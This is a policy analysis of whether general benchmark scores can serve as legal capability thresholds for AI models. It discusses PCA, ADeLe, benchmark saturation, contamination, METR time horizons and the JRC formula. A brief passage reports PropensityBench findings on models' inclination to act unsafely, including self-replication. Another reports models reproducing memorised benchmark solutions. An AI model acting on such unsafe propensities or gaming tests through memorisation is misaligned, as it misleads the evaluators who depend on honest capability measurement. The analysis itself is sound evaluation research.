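A single scale can't account for the scores of both people and AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of a benchmark called ARC-AGI and about as well as guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. An extension of Epoch's index that includes human test-takers therefore uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The number of axes is uncertain because only 6% of its table of scores was filled in, and identifying these axes required added assumptions,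 such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill.

This matters a great deal for a law that tries to set a threshold at "human expert level", because a model can be above that level on one axis and below it on another. It matters less for a law that only compares models with one another.

### Uneven profiles

The ADeLe Team also argue that it is inconsistent to accept both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", meaning that a model may solve a very hard problem but fail at an easy one.

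The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because PCA captures only differences between models and ignores any unevenness they all share. If every model in the invented table scored 30 points lower in biology, they would all have an obvious weakness, but the components and their percentages would stay the same. When one component explains most of the variance, it means that models differ mainly in overall level, not that any of them is equally good at everything.

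A regulator who knows only a model's overall level still has little idea of what the model can do. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is an attempt to fill this gap. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose 18 dimensions in advance instead of deriving them through analysis. These include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people believe.

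The method rates questions before it rates models. Each dimension has a rubric that scores how demanding a question is, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, if someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, a question about where she will look for it might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

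A model's ability on a dimension is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that have no higher demand on another dimension. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second dimension is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing averages would suggest that the model will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

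Zhou and colleagues compared the ability profiles of 15 models and found that one model could be stronger than another on some abilities and weaker on others. Knowledge depended mostly on size, so the largest models scored highest on it and small distilled models did badly. Models trained to reason at length gained most in logic, in identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds, even at 7 billion parameters. Profiles also helped to predict which questions a model would get right. On tasks that the predictor had not seen, it gave a randomly chosen question that the model got right a higher probability of success than one it got wrong between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

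This is good evidence that a profile contains information that an average leaves out, but not that models differ in 18 independent ways. The 18 dimensions describe different aspects of questions, but models' abilities on them largely rise and fall together. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of ADeLe scores for 21 models, finds steady improvement over time on every dimension.

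The current version of ADeLe also has limits that matter for the most advanced models. No question has a rating above 5, and the best models have already passed that level on every dimension. The questions are text only, with no tools or agent tasks, and the 21 models tested do not include Claude, the family behind Epoch's extra component. The calculation can also obscure the uneven profiles it is meant to reveal. If a model is excellent at mathematics but knows little chemistry, and it fails a question that requires a lot of mathematics and some chemistry, the failure counts against its mathematics score.

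Lawmakers still need a yes-or-no answer. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using ADeLe to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. It measures four broad domains and merges them into one measure of generality. Merging them seems reasonable for deciding whether a model is general, since that depends on breadth, but it would be much less reasonable for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

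### Whether a general score predicts dangerous abilities

Neither hacking nor building biological weapons is among the 18 dimensions or the components in the studies above. A regulator therefore needs to know how closely a general score correlates with those abilities.

Models' dangerous knowledge correlates closely with their general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares general capability with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.93 for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, though they appear as negative in the paper, only because it reverses the test's scoring. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

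A correlation of 0.9 still allows exceptions. If scores followed a bell curve, about one in 40 models with an exactly average general score would score higher in biology than 80% of all models. The correlation would also be weaker among the models a threshold has to separate, because their general scores are close together. If those scores were spread half as widely as in the full sample and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to about 0.72.

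Answering questions about hacking is also different from being able to hack. *Safetywashing* found correlations, again ignoring sign, of only 0.38 for base models and 0.50 for chat models between general capability and scores on a test of software exploits. The test is part of a set called CybersecEval2, where the correlations were mostly weaker and less consistent than on WMDP. Several other tests in the set measure how often a model responds safely, so their scores depend on the model's willingness as well as its ability.

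A model's general capability is a poor predictor of how likely it is to behave unsafely. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to behave unsafely in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-replication. Safety on this measure had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a widely used rating of general ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated near the top in ability and was among the models most inclined to behave unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also rated highly but was much less inclined to do so than most.

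*FUSE* (2026) ranks twelve models by their dangerous knowledge, their defences against harmful requests and the severity of the harm when those defences fail. The rank correlations among the three measures range from 0.33 to 0.56, and with so few models none is statistically reliable. Measuring knowledge does not appear to be a good substitute for measuring the other two.

For an initial filter, the weak link with willingness is a smaller problem than the exceptions in ability. A compute threshold does not measure willingness either, and a developer or user can often change a model's willingness after training. The exceptions in ability are dangerous models that a filter would miss.

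### A specialist in one field

AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is an extreme example of an uneven profile. Epoch AI points out that asking it to do anything else made no sense. It would have scored close to zero on a general index, and no one would have learned of its skill at Go from that score.

In the invented table, model F is the equivalent example for biology. Its average is 50, the same as C's, and C is ordinary at everything. But F's biology score of 90 is the highest in the table by more than 20 points. A threshold set at an average of 60 would select D and E and miss F. Lowering it to 50 would catch F, but it would also catch C and still miss a similar specialist with slightly worse maths.

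How likely such a model is depends on which of Epoch's two worlds is closer to the truth. Most current developers try to build models that do everything, and the correlations above come from those models. These correlations are weak evidence about a small model trained heavily on virology. The fine-tuning experiment on school mathematics showed that narrow gains can require few resources, at least where good training data are easy to produce.

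Specialist models may pose less risk than their expertise suggests, because carrying out an attack also takes planning, troubleshooting and the ability to follow long instructions, which are closer to general capability. A model with only expert knowledge of viruses might be of limited use by itself. But a competent person or a general-purpose model could supply the missing skills, so specialist models still pose some risk.

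Adding more benchmarks to a general index does not help unless they test the dangerous field, and even then averaging dilutes their effect on the index. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly argue that coding tests would be no use for assessing a model's abilities in biology. A separate test for each dangerous field, with its own threshold, would catch F at once, but someone would have to choose the fields and set the thresholds.

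When broadly trained models differ widely in strength, one general capability score is enough to separate those that deserve a closer look from those that probably don't. It is not enough to choose safeguards, distinguish models with similar scores, or identify a model that is strong in only one area. Training compute has the same limits, because a small specialized model may need little of it, and among general-purpose models it mainly tracks the same overall level that a general score measures. The many dimensions of capability are therefore a good reason to test dangerous abilities separately, but a weak reason to prefer compute to a general score as the initial filter.

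## How long benchmarks remain useful

A general capability score could be about as good an initial filter as training compute, but only if it still works years after lawmakers adopt it. Heim and Koessler briefly object that benchmarks may quickly become outdated. This objection covers several problems that affect a law in different ways. One is saturation, and another is contamination, when a benchmark's tasks or answers get into a model's training data. Some tasks contain mistakes from the start, so correct answers count as wrong. Every score also depends on the tools, instructions and computing budget the model receives.

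### Four recent benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Interactive environments that people can solve | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |
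| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74.9% (about August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) |

The ARC-AGI figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs those benchmarks. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the FrontierMath figures in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The SWE-bench figures come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in which the company explained why it had stopped reporting the score, 18 months after releasing the benchmark.

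FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 each went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months. They were informative for even less time, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models when all of them fail or all of them pass. On Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and its later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached roughly 88% on the corrected set, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026).

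These are famous cases, though, and they are famous partly because they fell so fast. A wider sample gives a less dramatic picture.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, most of which the large developers currently use. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. They call it stagnation when the best models are bunched at a low score, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

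Their index of saturation runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−(d/e)²)

Here d is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, and e is the statistical error in that gap. Akhtar and colleagues calculate e as if a test of n questions had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the error is about 7.5 percentage points and the index is 0.93, which they class as very high. If the fifth-best model scored 80%, the index would be about 0.11.

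Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, Akhtar and colleagues' threshold for high saturation. This count is sensitive to how the error is calculated. In the example above, using all 400 questions in place of √400 would cut the error to 1.7 points and the index from 0.93 to 0.24, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same band, though the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed.

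High saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It affected 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats it as only suggestive. The sample may understate the effect of age, because old benchmarks that developers had already dropped were less likely to be included. But more than two in five of the newer benchmarks had already stopped separating the best models, so a legislature can't count on a new benchmark to stay useful for much more than two years.

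Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated, but by July 2026 the best models scored about 98% on its first version.

### Ranking models and passing them

Suppose a regulator in 2025 chose a test of 200 programming problems and set the pass mark at 70%, because specialists judged that a model able to solve 140 of them could do serious damage. The leading models at the time scored 45%, 62% and 74%. Three years later, the leading models score 97%, 98% and 98%, and a small model from another company scores 66%.

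The test is now saturated and can't show which of the three leading models is best. But solving 140 of those problems takes the same skill as it did in 2025, and a pass mark of 140 still correctly separates the three leading models from the small one. A fixed pass mark can therefore keep its meaning on a test that no longer ranks the best models, and an initial filter only needs to make that coarse distinction. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends care with saturated benchmarks, but says they may still serve as a coarse filter when they have become unreliable for fine ordering.

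When a benchmark saturates, the regulator loses the ability to raise the threshold. If specialists decide in 2028 that the danger begins well above the level they first thought, the regulator will need a harder test, because this one has almost no room between 98% and full marks. With compute, it could simply raise the threshold.

Whether a fixed threshold stays useful as more models pass it also depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule targets a skill that is dangerous in anyone's hands, every model above the threshold needs attention, at least until defences improve. But the threshold no longer works for a rule meant to cover only the few most advanced models, because it doesn't separate them from the rest, even though passing it still indicates the same level of skill.

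The argument so far assumes that a score of 70% reflects the same ability in 2028 as in 2025. Faulty tasks, contamination and changes in set-up all undermine that assumption, even before models reach the benchmark's ceiling.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python programs. Each task gives the model a real bug report, and the model has to change the code to fix the bug. Tests hidden from the model then check the result. Because some tasks were unfair, OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

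Many of these tasks were still unfair. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they could reject correct solutions. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests also checked that two others had been fixed.

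Those faults lower the highest score a model can fairly reach. The 59.4% of audited tasks with faults amount to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If a model could not fairly solve any of these, and every other task was sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark was 80.9%. Models could have reached a seemingly demanding pass mark of 90% mainly through luck or memorization.

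Unpublished tests also contain errors. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of the whole set. Of the 50 Tier 4 problems, all written and vetted by expert mathematicians, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7.

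Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The correction therefore matters less to people who only want to know which model is best at mathematics than to a regulator with a fixed pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70% on the 200-problem test, and 40 problems have faulty checks that reject every correct answer. To pass, a model has to solve 140 of the 160 sound problems, or 87.5% of them. Once the 40 are repaired, a model of the same ability will score about 87.5% on the whole test, so leaving the mark at 70% would lower the standard considerably without anyone having decided to do so.

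Small corrections also matter when a test is short. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem and in the wording of another, and adjusted several models' scores. Each problem was worth about two percentage points.

### Contamination

SWE-bench tasks come from public code that developers also use as training data, so models can be trained on both the problem and its solution before the test. OpenAI looked for signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash by using GPT-5 to question each model about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original solutions or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

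Contamination makes faulty tasks worse because a model trained on the original repair can reproduce the arbitrary function name that the hidden tests require. It can then pass where a more capable model that hasn't seen the repair would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the task description did not call for and the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about equal to the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

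Unlike faults that affect every model equally, contamination can distort the ranking of models as well as which ones pass. A model that can solve 60% of problems it has not seen should fail the 200-problem test, where the pass mark is 70%. If its training data included the answers to 60 of the problems, it will get those right and solve 60% of the other 140, which is 84. Its total is 144, or 72%, so it passes. Another model with the same ability will fail if its training data included none of the answers.

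Training on the test inflates a model's score, so the rule catches some models that are weaker than they look. For an initial filter, that matters less than missing a dangerous model. But if a regulator raises the threshold to compensate, the rule will miss capable models whose developers kept the test out of their training data.

### The set-up of the test

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model during a long task. It would have met a legal threshold of 80% with the second harness but not with the first. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

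Customers may well use a model with the tools its developer built for it, however, and the higher figure of 99.9% is then closer to the performance they get. In the 200-problem example, suppose the model that solved 120 problems in 2025 gets better tools and a larger budget in 2028, and solves another 24. It now scores 144, or 72%, the same as the contaminated model, but its additional ability is real. A regulator who has only the score cannot tell whether the gain came from contamination or from better tools and a larger budget.

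A regulator could prescribe the set-up in detail. FrontierMath comes close to this, with instructions that limit each Python calculation to 30 seconds on hardware typical for 2025. Keeping such limits makes scores from different years comparable, but as customers get better tools, the test will increasingly understate what the model can do for them. Updating the limits brings the test closer to what customers use but makes scores less comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its set-up for that benchmark in February 2026, so a comparison across that date mixes improvements in the models with improvements in the set-up.

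Results vary between runs partly by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro, one through OpenAI's web application and one with Epoch's usual set-up. The model solved six problems (13%) each time, but not the same six. Across both tests, it solved eight different problems (17%). A rule has to specify how many attempts count, just as it has to specify which operations count as training.

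### Measuring tasks in human working time

Percentages on different benchmarks have no common scale. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a newer test may plainly be harder than MMLU, but nobody can say how much harder. To get around this, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that a model's ability be measured by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a person needs to do them.

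METR first paid skilled programmers to do the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. In a simple form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself works, and it usually works several times faster than a person.

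Hours are an attractive unit for a law meant to last because they have no maximum, so METR can add longer tasks without changing what a two-hour horizon means. In the 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but any set of tasks can measure it only up to a certain length. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Little more than three months later, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The August version of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still included the warning.

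Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that length, including many that the model fails. With five tasks, one more success moves the measured rate by 20 percentage points. METR runs each task six times, but the repeated runs add limited information because a model tends to get the same result on a task each time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about two hours and failed every time on another third.

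The human times are uncertain too. According to METR (2026), errors in them probably inflate the horizons of the most capable models. It suggests correcting them might lower those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of the data by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37.

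In that reanalysis, the estimated growth rate changed much less than the horizons themselves. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect it. Forecasters mainly need the trend, but a legal threshold, such as a horizon of eight hours, depends on the horizon's absolute level, which is less certain.

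Equal ratios on the scale do not represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible relation between human time and difficulty for AI to the results of 26 models. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This complicates comparisons of rates of progress across the scale. It matters less for a fixed threshold of eight hours, which only requires that an eight-hour horizon continue to represent the same level of capability.

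The tasks also come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a threshold in hours would have to specify the kind of work.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. So there is still plenty of work that the best models do badly. But when the score depends on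 whether staff find something useful, a regulator would need some assurance that different staff in 2030 would judge by the same standard.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions secret is the usual defence against contamination. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark, and admits that this takes a lot of resources. It also recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, as a stopgap, but later withdrew that advice. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can find mistakes. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and its errors remained until its owner looked for them.

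Someone also has to keep the test problems secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups. In the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the others, which might suggest contamination. In Tier 4, however, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 20 Tier 4 problems were held back, so each one changed the score by five percentage points, and a hidden set that small would reveal only flagrant contamination.

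Keeping a benchmark's questions private does little to prevent saturation, since models can get better at a kind of problem without seeing those questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions removes old ones before they leak widely or become too easy, but it makes scores somewhat less comparable between versions. METR's estimates for models it had already tested changed when it enlarged its set of tasks, even though it kept the same unit and method. A legal threshold of 70% has to mean the same on this year's questions as on last year's, so someone must test a group of models on both versions or find another way to link them on one scale. Old models may no longer be available for this testing.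 The work also has to be repeated for each new version, and METR reports that measuring a single model takes at least one or two weeks even with the tasks already in place.

Longer tasks take more work to calibrate. If three people each spend a month on a task to establish how long it takes, that task alone requires three months of skilled work, and a reliable test needs dozens of tasks. Estimating the times takes less work, but the unit is then based on opinion rather than measurement.

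The most direct response to saturation is to choose problems that nobody has solved, since their solutions cannot be in the training data. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems from a collection of open mathematical questions associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs without a human judge, and every model may spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two of the 68 (3%).

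A full run costs up to $20,400 per model, which is little for a large developer. The test's difficulty is a greater drawback for a regulator. A model could be dangerous long before it could solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve, so a regulator relying on a pass mark would act far too late. Near the bottom of the scale, one lucky proof would also raise a model's score by 1.5 points. Each problem is useful only until someone publishes a proof, because later models can learn that proof in training.

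## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Even the hardest benchmarks eventually stop being useful. A law could avoid depending on any one of them by combining several into a single score and replacing each as it becomes outdated. Like training compute, the score would be one number, and it could remain useful after all the original benchmarks had been replaced.

Hobbhahn and colleagues designed such a score for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The EU AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The JRC method would use benchmark results to identify these models, though its designers leave open whether it is suitable for deciding a model's legal classification.

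### The JRC formula

The worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. GPQA-diamond consists of difficult science questions, MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. The calculation has five steps:

1. Test a wide range of models on all the benchmarks and put the scores in a table.
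2. Standardise the scores. For each benchmark, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Without this step, the benchmarks with the widest spread would dominate.
3. Apply PCA and keep the first component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
4. For each model, multiply the standardised scores by these weights and add up the results.
5. Choose a reference model that the regulator considers borderline, and use its total as the threshold.

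The means, standard deviations and weights stay fixed until the next revision, so steps 2 to 4 reduce to one line:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, or 0.98 with the rounded weights shown here. An extra ten percentage points on GPQA-diamond adds 0.33 to a model's combined score, compared with 0.20 for HumanEval, mainly because GPQA-diamond scores varied less, so a ten-point lead there is more unusual. After standardisation, each of the four benchmarks has between 23% and 26% of the weight.

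PCA therefore adds little in this case. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that can weight each benchmark at one quarter. GPT-4o's plain average is 63.8%, which lawmakers could explain to the public much more easily than 0.99.

### The data behind it

The weights in the JRC score come from the benchmark scores of 33 models, and the first component explained 69% of the variance in those scores. Nine models reached the JRC score's threshold, including GPT-4o itself. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, which is below that threshold, although its training compute was almost four times the EU's compute threshold.

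The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. With o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, as the reference, the threshold would have been 2.79 and only two of the 33 models would have reached it. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they picked GPT-4o arbitrarily, and that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. They leave the choice to the regulator, who would have to base it on law, policy and risk.

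Some of the data are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 73% on MATH level 5, compared with 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for the larger Llama 2 13B. The Llama 2 7B figure may be one of the few missing scores that the researchers estimated statistically. They call the exercise a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

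They also used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in every score | 0.97 |
| Random errors of about 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
| Removing one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
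| Removing two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Removing 20 of the 33 models | 0.98 |
| Removing 30 of the 33 models | 0.81 |

Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs changed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

That conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but for a law, the score mostly has to be accurate near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Independent errors of 2.5 points on the four benchmarks would produce an error of about 0.13 in the total. With the threshold fixed at 0.99, Mistral Large would then cross it by luck about one time in three. A regulator could retest models that score close to the threshold.

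### Cut-offs before the final score

To save money, the JRC proposal tests models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next cut-offs are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that pass both go on to the remaining benchmarks and a final score. Here are two invented models:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
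|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 45% | 50% | 90% | 0.97 |
| Q | 60% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 1.63 |

P passes every cut-off but narrowly misses the threshold of 0.99. This is intended, since the cut-offs only decide which models take the later tests. Two of the 33 real models, Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro, were in the same position.

Q is more of a problem, because it would clear the threshold easily but its 60% on MMLU-Pro rules it out before anyone calculates its score. The formula lets Q's strength in maths make up for its weaker general knowledge, but the cut-offs don't. Lowering the first cut-off would let Q through, but no cut-off is completely safe, because a model with full marks on the other three benchmarks would score 2.30 even if it got every MMLU-Pro question wrong.

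None of the 33 models was in Q's position, and all nine that reached the threshold scored at least 68% on MMLU-Pro. The percentages are also illustrative. Still, the models most likely to fall into this gap are specialists, which a general score already tends to miss.

As a partial remedy, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the JRC, recommends adding tests of specific harms. The more expensive tests would go to models that are either above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk fields. Testing models intended for high-risk fields could catch some specialist models, provided that developers declare the models' intended use.

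### How soon the formula would need replacing

The highest possible score is 4.90, for a model with full marks on all four benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 3.11 in the JRC data from early 2025, already more than halfway from GPT-4o to the maximum. A model that got 95% on every benchmark would score 4.39, and one that got 98% would score 4.70. That difference of 0.31 compares with 2.11 between GPT-4o and o3-mini.

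Hobbhahn and colleagues would remove a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule removes benchmarks too late. By May 2025 they thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer separated the best models, but the three best scores in their data were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so it did not count as saturated. They would let the regulator lower the ceiling for a benchmark with mislabelled answers, but someone has to find the errors first.

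The full proposal adds two benchmarks of longer practical work: 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. At least four of the six have since lost most of their value for ranking the best models:

- HumanEval and MATH level 5 had little room left from the start, with best scores of 97.0% and 95.2% in the JRC data.
- On GPQA-diamond, the best score in the JRC data was 71.7%. By August 2026 it was 94.6%, according to the extension of Epoch's index that includes human test-takers.
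- OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and contamination. A representative sample of 50 tasks would include about eight of those that OpenAI found faulty.

Hobbhahn and colleagues thought MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated when they wrote. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks in the current Epoch Capabilities Index, and MMLU-Pro, HumanEval and MLE-bench are not on it. Their absence does not prove that they are saturated, since the list includes some very old tests.

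A threshold fixed at GPT-4o's level could remain usable despite these problems, because saturated benchmarks can still separate strong models from weak ones. But the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as those models improve, and the formula leaves little room to raise it.

For this reason, the JRC proposal calls for reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Changing the benchmarks or the table of models changes the means and weights, so a score of 0.99 would not mean the same thing from one edition to the next.

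The reference model can link the two editions. The regulator tests GPT-4o on the new benchmarks and uses its score as the new threshold. This only works while GPT-4o is available and the new benchmarks are easy enough for it to solve some of the problems. If it scored zero on a very hard benchmark, the regulator couldn't tell how far it was from solving one.

The regulator could then switch to a newer reference model, but that would change the standard as well as the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest putting the threshold between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it. Someone would first have to decide which models belong in that group, so the formula would only formalise that judgement.

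### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not need every model to take every test. Epoch treats models and benchmarks somewhat like players and puzzles in chess, where both can have ratings on the same scale. A player who solves hard puzzles gets a high rating, and so does a puzzle that strong players fail to solve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation between them:

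p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the model's expected score on the benchmark, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the observed scores.

Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the old one and model Y scores 80%. On the new one, Y scores 20% and model Z scores 50%. By the formula, Y is about 14 points above X on the combined scale, and Z is about 14 points above Y. Z is therefore about 28 points above X, although the two were never run on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts, without running Z on the old benchmark, that it would score 94% there.

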